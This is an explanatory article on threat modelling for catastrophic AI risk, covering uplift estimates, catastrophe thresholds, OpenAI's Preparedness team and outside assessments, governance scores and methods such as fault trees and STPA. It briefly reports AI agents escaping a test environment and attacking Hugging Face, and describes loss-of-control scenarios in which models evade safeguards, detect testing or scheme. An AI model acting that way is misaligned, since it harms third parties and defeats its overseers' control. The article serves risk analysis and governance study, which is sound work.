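# Anticipating how advanced AI could cause catastrophe: threat modelling and early-warning indicators

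## What threat modelling for catastrophic AI risk is

Threat modelling for catastrophic AI risk means describing, step by step, how an AI model could lead to harm on the scale of mass death or many billions of dollars in damage, and keeping that description up to date. AI developers, outside evaluators and some governments do this work. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because an ability that opens a new way to do harm will probably appear there first. The written description is called a threat model, and it covers who or what could cause the harm, the steps involved, the defences against it, and what the AI model adds.

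The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is. Anyone judging a threat model therefore has no agreed standard to compare it with, and needs to know what each part of it is for.

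### Origins in computer security

Threat modelling comes from software engineering. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) dates the company's first documented method to a 1999 internal paper, though people there had modelled threats informally before then. By 2008 Microsoft's engineers followed four steps. They drew a diagram of how data moves through the software, listed what could go wrong at each element, chose a remedy for each threat, and checked the result, including whether the diagram still matched the code. A typical diagram had between 10 and 150 elements. When a reviewer asked for evidence that this was the right approach, Shostack replied that he claimed only that it was useful. The same question applies to threat modelling for AI, where it is even harder to check a model against events.

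Phishing shows what goes into a threat model. A thief who wants to empty a stranger's bank account writes an email that looks as if it came from the bank, leads the customer to type a password into a fake web page, gets the one-time code that the bank sends to the customer's phone, and moves the money out before anyone stops the transfer. The thief is the source of harm, these four actions are the steps, and the loss of the customer's savings is the outcome. The defences are the spam filter, the one-time code, the bank's checks on unusual payments and the customer's suspicion. Shostack uses phishing as an example of what goes wrong when engineers leave people out of their threat models. If the thief has an AI model, the threat model also has to cover what the AI contributes. It might write fluent emails in any language but be little help against a bank that holds large transfers for a day.

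Most harms can happen in more than one way. Schneier's *Attack Trees* gives the example of a safe, which a burglar can open by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting through the metal, or arranging a faulty installation and coming back later. A thicker door would not stop a burglar who found the combination written down, so a threat model has to cover defence as well as attack. The definition in the *threat modeling* entry of the glossary from NIST, the US standards agency, covers both.

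In security, "threat" often means an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) keeps to that sense and defines threat modelling as anticipating how threat actors might use frontier AI to cause harm. But some harms have no attacker. In loss of control, an AI system causes harm by acting against its operators' intentions, without anyone misusing it. For this reason, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids the term and uses "risk pathway modeling" instead. Jackson and colleagues use "threat model" for both kinds of harm. This broader usage is convenient and harmless as long as threat modellers remember that the AI system itself can be the source of the threat.

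### Abilities, routes and harms

An ability is something a model can do, a harm is something that happens to people or property, and a route is the chain of steps from the model's abilities or behaviour to the harm. Chin similarly separates hazard, event and consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant biological abilities, the event is the release of the biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The same abilities help medical researchers, and they lead to a weapon only if somebody sets out to build one and completes every other step.

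Developers use capability evaluations to test what a model can do when pushed to do its best. Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves", and argue against reading a high score as a high risk.

Some invented numbers for the bank theft show why. Suppose the thief produces a convincing email 80% of the time; the customer then gives up the password 25% of the time; the thief then gets the one-time code 10% of the time; and the transfer then goes through 50% of the time. The chance of success against any one customer is

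0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%.

If the thief uses an AI model with a perfect score at writing convincing emails, the first figure rises to 100% and the chance of success to 1.25%. If the thief instead uses a model that writes no better than the thief but helps obtain the one-time code 40% of the time, the chance of success rises to 4%. Obtaining the code is the bottleneck, the step that most limits success, so an evaluation of writing ability would rank the two models in the wrong order.

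If the writing model also lets the thief approach 10,000 customers instead of 100, the expected number of thefts goes from 1 to 125, and most of that increase comes from the larger number of customers rather than better emails. Jackson and colleagues list several ways AI can increase the risk from cyberattacks. It can raise the odds of success at individual steps, allow more attacks in the same time, enable novices who could not have tried before, and help coordinate one stage with the next. The most important of these differs between scenarios.

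Uplift is how much an AI model raises an actor's chance of success over what the actor could do without it. In the example, the second model gives an uplift of three percentage points, or a factor of four. The Frontier Model Forum uses the related idea of marginal risk, and asks whether a model adds danger or is only about as useful to an attacker as existing tools such as a search engine. Uplift depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a thief who can already use the AI models on the market, each new model may add a little and look harmless while the total risk grows. The Forum calls this "risk creep" and treats the choice between a fixed baseline and a moving one as an open question. Jackson and colleagues expect that, as people use AI in everything they do, it will become harder to tell what attackers could achieve without it, and analysts may have to run experiments with recruited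 participants to find out.

Test scores are also imperfect measures of ability. The experts at the workshop worried about benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on which models already score near the maximum, developers tuning models to the test, and models that can tell when they are being tested. What a model can do also depends on the tools around it, so Jackson and colleagues want risk models to cover the whole AI system rather than the model alone. Capability evaluations are still good evidence of whether an ability exists, but a threat model is needed to connect that evidence to a harm.

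### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic harm means, roughly, mass death or many billions of dollars in damage, but published lines differ a great deal.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers enacted in September 2025, sets a low threshold. The law's text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to destroying or damaging property worth more than $1 billion. Jackson and colleagues' summary of the law mentions only the deaths, but an attack that put 60 people in hospital and killed nobody could also qualify.

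The law is narrower in other respects. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight. A billion-dollar cyberattack in which a gang closely supervised the model would seem to fall outside the definition, as would two thousand unconnected thefts of a million dollars each. The law also includes a rough test of uplift, since it excludes the risk from information that anyone could get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model of this general kind.

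The UK sets a higher threshold. Its 2025 National Risk Register, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, defines an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes catastrophic as the highest of five levels of impact, with large numbers of casualties and high economic costs.

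FEMA, the US federal agency for disaster response, defines a catastrophic incident without a numerical threshold. Its *Glossary and Acronyms* (2008) describes one as an incident with "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" that severely affects the population, the economy or the functions of government, among other things. The Forum also quotes this definition. Congress has added a higher tier, "global catastrophic risk", which the U.S. Code uses for events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, with emerging technologies among the possible causes. Chin's threshold, which gives several million deaths as an example, is closer to this higher tier.

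Chin's threshold of several million people is tens of thousands of times higher than California's 50, and the choice of threshold determines how much work a team has to do. The lower threshold would include a poisoning at one large building, while the higher one would limit the list to pandemics, wars and similar events. A team should write down its threshold before looking for routes to catastrophe, because otherwise members who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a route belongs on the list.

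### How AI differs from nuclear power and aviation

Other industries have estimated the chance of disasters for decades. The landmark example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities using fault trees and event trees, which are diagrams of how one failure leads to another. Jackson and colleagues draw inspiration from the study but doubt that its methods carry over to AI without considerable adaptation.

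One difficulty is that a frontier model's abilities are open-ended. The classical method assumes that engineers can name in advance the ways a system might fail. A reactor has a single purpose and a parts list, and even Microsoft's engineers had a diagram of at most about 150 elements. Nobody can draw an equivalent diagram for a model that will help with chemistry, computer code and persuasion in settings its developer has never seen.

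Unlike a mechanical fault, the danger also adapts to safeguards, as a thief looks for a way round a new security check. The Frontier Model Forum points out that risk management in aviation deals mostly with unintentional failures, whereas frameworks for frontier AI give much more weight to deliberate misuse. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the AI system itself works to get past the safeguards. A probability estimated for last year's attackers or models may therefore be wrong this year.

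Threat modellers for AI also have no past AI catastrophes to count. Reactor analysts had few meltdowns to study, but they could start from how often individual components had failed. Threat modellers have few good figures even for the individual steps towards a catastrophe, so any numbers they give often come from consulting experts. The evidence is better for chemical attacks and cyberattacks, because people have carried these out without AI and those cases supply a baseline. For autonomous behaviour by AI systems, the Forum wrote in 2025 that the risks were "entirely novel" and that no established way of assessing them existed. Incident databases will help only slowly, since, as Jackson and colleagues note, the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities do not record what AI contributed.

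### Why the work never finishes

A threat model for AI goes out of date quickly. Each new model or update can make a step that used to defeat attackers easy. Users find uses for a model that its developer did not foresee, and some developers study how customers use their models partly to catch risks that nobody had listed. Defences also get stronger or weaker, as when a bank replaces one-time codes with physical security keys or a hospital falls behind on software updates. In its risk register, the UK government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious risks over two, on the grounds that malicious threats can change much more quickly.

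A review just before release would also come too late for some harms, because developers use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round their oversight, and to send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also review their overall safety framework at least once a year, which seems infrequent for reviewing the threat models themselves.

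According to the Frontier Model Forum, the most extreme harms typically lack adequate warning signs before they appear in full. If that is right, the warning has to come from something earlier on the route to harm, such as a rise in ability at the bottleneck step, rather than from the first signs of the harm itself. Each route needs separate evidence that such an indicator changes early enough.

Threat modelling runs as a cycle. An organisation's threat modellers look for routes to catastrophic harm, break each route into steps, and estimate how likely each step is to succeed with and without the AI model. They then choose early-warning indicators, which are measurable things they expect to change before a route opens. For each route, they set a danger threshold, the level of capability at which they judge the route open unless safeguards are in place. They also set an alert level, far enough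 below the threshold to leave time to act. They test whether the indicators would have given enough lead time, which is the time between a warning and the event it warns of, and revise whatever failed. They may have to revise the list of routes itself, since a missed warning can mean that the harm came by a route nobody had listed.

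## Giving someone the job: mandate, independence and access

OpenAI has advertised for someone to run this cycle full time. The undated advertisement, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, offers $325,000 plus equity to someone who will "own" the company's approach to identifying, modelling and forecasting the gravest risks from its models. The Preparedness team works on AI threats that could become extremely severe. It tracks what models can do and how they tend to misbehave, tries to have safeguards ready before the threats arrive, and maintains the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on catastrophic risk.

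### The duties of a threat modeller

OpenAI's threat modeller writes and maintains threat models for every kind of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and attack planning. The job also covers harms that need no attacker, such as loss of control and the dangers of self-improving AI systems. OpenAI also wants the threat modeller to make forecasts based on technical foresight, simulated attacks and emerging trends.

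Most of the other duties connect the threat models to other people's work. The threat modeller helps the evaluators check that their tests cover the severe risks that frontier models increase. In the bank thief example, the threat modeller would point out that a test of email writing misses the bottleneck, and ask for a test of whether the model helps the thief get the one-time code. The threat modeller also works with the company's biology and cybersecurity leads to estimate how much risk remains after the safeguards, and to design better safeguards based on the threat models. Another duty is to explain to colleagues why an expensive safeguard is worth having and when it has to be ready, which is hard because they will notice the expense immediately but may never see the harm the safeguard prevents.

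OpenAI looks for deep experience in a field such as security or national security, a strong grasp of research on AI alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend), and knowledge of how evaluations work. Few people will have all of this. At the workshop Jackson and colleagues describe, participants thought building a risk model takes both specialist knowledge of a field and an understanding of how AI changes the way people operate in it, and noted that the two are not always found together.

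The duties amount to modelling, advising and explaining. None of them includes a power to stop or delay a release.

### The Preparedness team, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, with Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, as its head. (The newsletter Obsolete dates it to December.) The Decoder, an AI news site, reported at the time that the team would cover persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that copy themselves and adapt. One of its first questions was what malicious actors could do with a stolen frontier model. It also ran a public contest on preventing catastrophic misuse, offering up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits, and planned to look for recruits among the best entrants.

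Its leaders did not stay long. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning, without announcing it publicly, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. By April 2025 Candela had left the post too, to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now handled preparedness work, covering areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff whose leadership rotates every year. So the dispersal that made news in 2026 had begun at least a year earlier.

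In December 2025, OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) gave the exact pay as $555,000 plus equity and quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive, warning that the job would be stressful. Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, took the job in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman planned to work with him on changes across the company.

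Five months later OpenAI reorganised again. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that the company was merging safety with research under a new vice-president. That month OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relays the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI called the change streamlining, as Dent (2026), *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness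 team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, also reported. The change came ahead of a planned stock market flotation. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, adds that Scandinaro was staying to focus on self-improving AI systems.

OpenAI denied the report. Constantin's article and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) both quote a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. When Constantin added the denial on 18 August, the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

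Neither side disputes that separate senior people are responsible for biological and cyber risks, but they disagree about whether those people still belong to a Preparedness team. Constantin concluded that no single team now had an overview of the risks. By OpenAI's account, Jain would have that overview while also running the rest of the safety work. It would be more useful for an outsider to know whether anyone still does the advertised job, which includes comparing routes from different fields and explaining which deserve the most expensive safeguards. The spokesperson did not make this clear.

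Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after a new model, Astra, came near the framework's critical threshold for cyber abilities. The job advertisement lists maintaining the framework among the Preparedness team's duties, so OpenAI was revising the document while it was in dispute with a newspaper over whether the team responsible for it still existed.

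### One team or specialists in each field

The main argument for a single team is that routes to catastrophe cross fields. The attack on Hugging Face concerned cybersecurity specialists because it was a break-in, and loss-of-control specialists because OpenAI's own agents carried it out. If the cybersecurity lead models only human attackers, and the loss-of-control lead assumes someone else has covered break-ins, both can work carefully and still miss that route. A single team can also apply one definition of catastrophe and one probability scale, which managers need to compare biological and cyber routes sensibly when deciding where to spend money.

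On the other hand, threat models depend on details that only specialists know. The workshop participants called domain expertise indispensable, especially for judging uplift. A microbiologist who has watched experiments fail will have a better idea than a generalist of which step is the bottleneck. Specialists who work alongside the people building evaluations and safeguards can also get a test changed in an afternoon. A central team also depends heavily on its head, and at least three people held that post at OpenAI in under three years.

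Scattering the work also has drawbacks. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

It is probably sensible to have both specialists and a central threat modeller. Specialists would write the threat models in their own fields, while one person with a small staff would keep the full list of routes to catastrophe, set common definitions and look for routes that no single field covers. OpenAI's advertisement describes roughly this arrangement, with a threat modeller who covers everything and works alongside the leads for biology and cybersecurity. If so, moving biologists into a biology team does little harm as long as the person with the full list remains.

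Few companies commit to such an arrangement in public. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. On the criterion of having a central function that coordinates all of a company's AI risk management, nine companies scored zero. NVIDIA scored highest, at 50%, for mentioning teams with the authority and expertise to intervene.

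### Inside or outside the company

A threat modeller employed by an AI company can see unreleased models, talk to the people who trained them and read the records of how customers use them. But that company pays the modeller's salary and may lose money if the threat model is alarming. Outsiders can report bad news more freely, but they have much less information to base it on.

Some participants in the workshop wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk models, and outside evaluators to validate, challenge or extend them with their own information. Participants also generally agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption, should trigger an update to the risk models. Whoever makes the update therefore needs access to that evidence. Jackson and colleagues list usage logs, incident databases and threat intelligence among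 the sources a risk modeller should follow, and much of this information is held inside companies.

OpenAI's dealings with outsiders in 2026 show how much outsiders' work depends on the terms they are given. After the July attack, two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site over three visits. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they rated the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

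In September Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access" to the company. Two months later OpenAI announced the arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all organisations that study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Their terms differ a good deal.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at the company approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. The blogger thezvi quotes the publication rules in *OpenAI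 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how these limits affect its conclusions, which is valuable because readers can then discount the report accordingly.

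The other assessments are narrower or more closely tied to OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. In October, METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as employees studying similar questions. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

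Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that interviews with employees matter because employees point out what an investigator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones is harsher, but its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so its verdict deserves some caution. The facts about access do not depend on that verdict, because several come from OpenAI and the assessors themselves.

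For threat modelling, the assessors' topics matter as much as their access. All four projects deal with alignment or with monitoring OpenAI's models. They could produce good evidence about loss of control, but none, as described, examines whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. According to thezvi, none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments either.

Sharing detailed threat models may also put outsiders and the public at risk, because a detailed threat model for a biological attack is partly a set of instructions. Workshop participants therefore favoured tiers of disclosure, with general findings for a wide audience and detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also raised the problem of liability. A company that reports a route to catastrophe before anyone has a defence against it may face lawsuits or bad publicity, so without some legal protection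 it has a strong reason to keep quiet.

### Advice or the power to delay a release

Anthropic's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, gives its Responsible Scaling Officer an unusual amount of formal power. The officer approves relevant decisions to train or deploy models and oversees how the company carries out its policy, including whether the work has enough resources. The Abu Dhabi company G42 instead uses a committee of four: its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel.

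OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's capabilities and the risk that remains after safeguards, then makes recommendations. Leadership decides, and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can reverse the decision. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release, and that it has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. It also writes that the advisory group "may" review these safety determinations, so the group's review is not guaranteed.

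Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", so a reader cannot tell who at the company could stop a release.

It seems better for the threat modeller to advise on releases and for somebody else to hold the veto. A person who approves releases has to work to release deadlines and acquires a record of past approvals to defend. If that person also writes the threat models, they will be tempted to adjust an estimate to fit a decision. But managers can overrule an adviser quietly, and a threat modeller whose warnings never delay anything will eventually stop being invited to meetings. The advice should therefore be in writing, with a copy to the board, and managers who override it should record why. Parts of this arrangement already exist. OpenAI's staff write reports on capabilities and safeguards for the Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, similar reports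 go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

### Who checks the threat modellers

Banks and other regulated businesses often divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who run the business, who take the risks and are responsible for controlling them. At an AI company, these would be the managers and engineers who train and release models. The second line is risk specialists, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal auditors, who work for the company but take no part in its operations. They check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs and report to the board.

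Threat modellers belong in the second line, but they can easily drift into the first. OpenAI's advertisement asks for someone to help design safeguards and to help estimate the risk that remains once they are in place. Anyone who does both is assessing their own work. The company could avoid this by giving the estimate to a colleague who had no part in the design.

An internal auditor would ask whether the threat modellers updated the biological threat model when a stronger AI model arrived, what evidence supports their choice of bottleneck, and what management did with their last warning. The question about evidence is the hardest and the easiest to skip. Stelling and colleagues point out that G42 promises audits of its compliance with its own policy, and that Anthropic limits its outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor who checks only compliance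 could confirm that a signed, dated threat model exists without noticing that it has the wrong bottleneck.

The scores for these arrangements are low. A score of 100% would mean that a company's framework fully meets the criterion.

| Arrangement in the company's framework | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies at 0% |
| Committee that advises management | OpenAI, 90% | Meta and Naver at 25%, Anthropic at 10% |
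| People who can challenge management's decisions | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| Internal audit of AI risk | Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies at 0%, OpenAI among them |
| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine companies at 10% or below |

Across all the criteria for risk governance, the median company scored 20% and the highest, Anthropic, scored 49%. A company that copied the best provision from each of its competitors would score 75%, much higher than it would by doing the same for the other parts of risk management. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because risk officers and audit committees have a long history in other industries, while good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If they are right, governance is the easiest part of risk management to improve.

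These numbers have limitations. All the reviewers worked at SaferAI, and one, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the standard they scored against. They judged what companies had published, and a company's internal procedures may be stronger or weaker than its published framework suggests. Frameworks also change. The review credits Anthropic with a commitment to pause training, but notes that the company removed its unilateral pause commitments from version 3 of its policy while the reviewers were still writing.

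Conflicts of interest can make outside checks fail. The workshop's clearest advice was that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. Participants suggested drawing evaluators from a pool, and Jackson and colleagues list random assignment as an idea for research. By the workshop's standard, Goodfire, which is to help OpenAI debug its training runs, should not audit those runs afterwards. Apollo's position is less clear. It has worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of training methods that OpenAI designed to stop models from scheming, and readers of its reports should know that. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments include rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

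### What the law requires

Measure 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing risk. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The framework is therefore the place to look for a named risk officer and that officer's powers. A company could be fined for leaving the post empty only if its framework promised to fill it. The law may therefore reward vague frameworks, and the reviewers found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in those they read.

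Courts may also begin to examine how companies organise their safety work. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

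### Whether a dedicated role changes what happens

The history of OpenAI's team is weak evidence either way. On both accounts, the company still had a Preparedness team, with a well-paid head, in July, but this did not stop its agents from attacking Hugging Face. After the date on which the *Financial Times* says the team ceased to exist, OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the live internet and held back a model. But those steps followed a public disaster, which would have focused attention on the risk however the company was organised. One would have to know what the threat modellers had warned of before July, and what managers did about it, to credit or blame them.

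Comparing companies is no easier. Stelling and colleagues scored documents but did not test whether companies with better scores make safer decisions. Counting incidents at each company would not answer that question and could make good governance look dangerous, because two of the three companies with the highest governance scores, Anthropic and OpenAI, also build some of the most capable models.

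A company could collect better evidence itself with little effort by keeping a dated log of every warning from its threat modellers, recording who received it and what decision followed. After a year or two, an internal auditor could use the log to count how often a warning had changed a release date, a safeguard or a test.

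## Finding the routes to catastrophe

A threat modeller begins by listing the routes by which an AI model could lead to catastrophic harm. They can work backward from a catastrophe, asking what it would require, or forward from what the model can do, asking what that could lead to.

### Working backward and forward

A public library might use an AI assistant to sort its email, take reservations and write to members. The librarians would most want to avoid a week in which they could not lend any books.

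Working backward, the librarians ask what could stop all lending for a week. Perhaps nobody can open the doors, the catalogue has vanished, or every book has been reserved, which keeps it behind the desk for a week. Then they look for causes of each. For example, the caretaker has the only key to the doors. He might go on holiday and email the library to say which neighbour has it. If the AI assistant files that email as spam, the doors stay shut. A librarian who started from the assistant's abilities would probably miss this, because sorting email looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the key.

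Working forward, the librarians consider each of the assistant's three abilities in turn. The assistant lets one member reserve any number of books, which again leads to the full holds shelf. It can also write to members, so it could send each of them someone else's borrowing record. The librarians would not have found this new route by working backward from a week without lending, because embarrassed members can still borrow books.

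Backward search therefore depends on having the right list of outcomes, and forward search depends on having the right list of abilities. If the assistant has an unknown ability that leads to a harm nobody has thought of, the librarians will miss it with both searches.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) search in both directions. In one example, they work backward from the mass manipulation of a society to advanced psychological modelling, and from there to a model with sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. They value backward search partly because it helps check whether the forward search was complete. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends combining the two. Some members of a team might start with a cyberattack that crashes a financial market and ask how AI could help, while others start with a model's abilities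 and ask how someone could misuse them.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to its causes. Analysts put the outcome at the top and the causes underneath, joined by OR if any one of them is enough and by AND if several must happen together. In the library's tree, three causes joined by OR sit below "no lending for a week". The lost catalogue has an AND beneath it, because someone must wipe the catalogue and the backup must also fail.

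The analysts then identify the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the outcome. One set contains two failures, the wiped catalogue and the failed backup. Filling the holds shelf takes only one failure, the assistant accepting an absurd reservation, so the librarians should probably start by limiting reservations.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares the main techniques and gives an AI example of each. Its fault tree has an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election at the top. The causes below it include convincing, personalised fakes, human overseers who fail to detect them, and recommendation algorithms that spread them.

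An AI model has no list of parts from which to build a fault tree, so fault trees are probably more useful for analysing the model's surroundings, such as what an attacker needs and which defences they would have to get past.

An event tree runs forward from one starting event through a series of yes-or-no questions. Touzet and colleagues start theirs with the release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can create convincing phishing schemes. The questions are whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. Depending on the answers, the outcome ranges from minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid. Each path through the tree is a complete route whose likelihood can be estimated.

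Event trees grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 endings, so analysts have to prune, and they may prune the wrong branches. A tree that ends safely when a defence holds also leaves out attackers' later attempts. Touzet and colleagues observe that a phisher whose first 100 attempts fail will use those failures to design the next one.

Analysts often use the two diagrams together, with an event tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree for each defence that might fail.

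### Harm when nothing breaks

Fault trees are good for finding failures, but some accidents happen while everything works as designed. Analysts can look for these with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that treats safety as a control problem.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a hazard analysis in four stages. First, analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what controls what, where a controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. Third, they take each instruction a controller can give and ask how it could be unsafe, for example because it comes too late or stops too soon. Finally, they write scenarios that explain how these unsafe instructions could come about.

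Suppose a library's AI assistant emails members at noon each day, and a librarian who can order it to stop reads a report on those emails at five o'clock. The report is accurate, the stop order works and the librarian is diligent, but by then 10,000 members have already received the wrong borrowing record. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur while every component in the control loop is operating properly. It treats bad timing as a particular problem for AI, because an AI system may act much faster than the people controlling it.

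STPA also produces checkable requirements. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) works through a hazard in which a deployed model outgrows its safeguards. Two of the requirements are that the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy, and that if they fall behind, the system must detect this and either upgrade them or restrict the model. A reviewer can then ask who or what at the company would detect the shortfall.

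The method needs a control structure to analyse, so it suits a company's release process or the AI agents the company runs internally, but it is much less help with a criminal group that has stolen a model and takes instructions from nobody. It also gives no probabilities, so a team that finds 200 unsafe instructions needs another way to decide which to deal with first.

### Structured hazard lists

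Teams tend to return to the risks everyone already talks about. Wisakanto and colleagues try to prevent this with a structured list of hazards under four main headings: the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do (such as use the internet), and which parts of society or nature it could affect. Each heading divides into narrower ones, down to individual hazards.

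The assessors take one item at a time, imagine it at the highest plausible level for the system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis, because it can show that only one missing ability prevents a harm. The assessors also ask what happens if the system does something harmful very well or fails at something useful. Finally, they look at items in pairs. In the library, knowing members' borrowing records and being able to send email without approval are each harmless alone, but together they make the leak possible.

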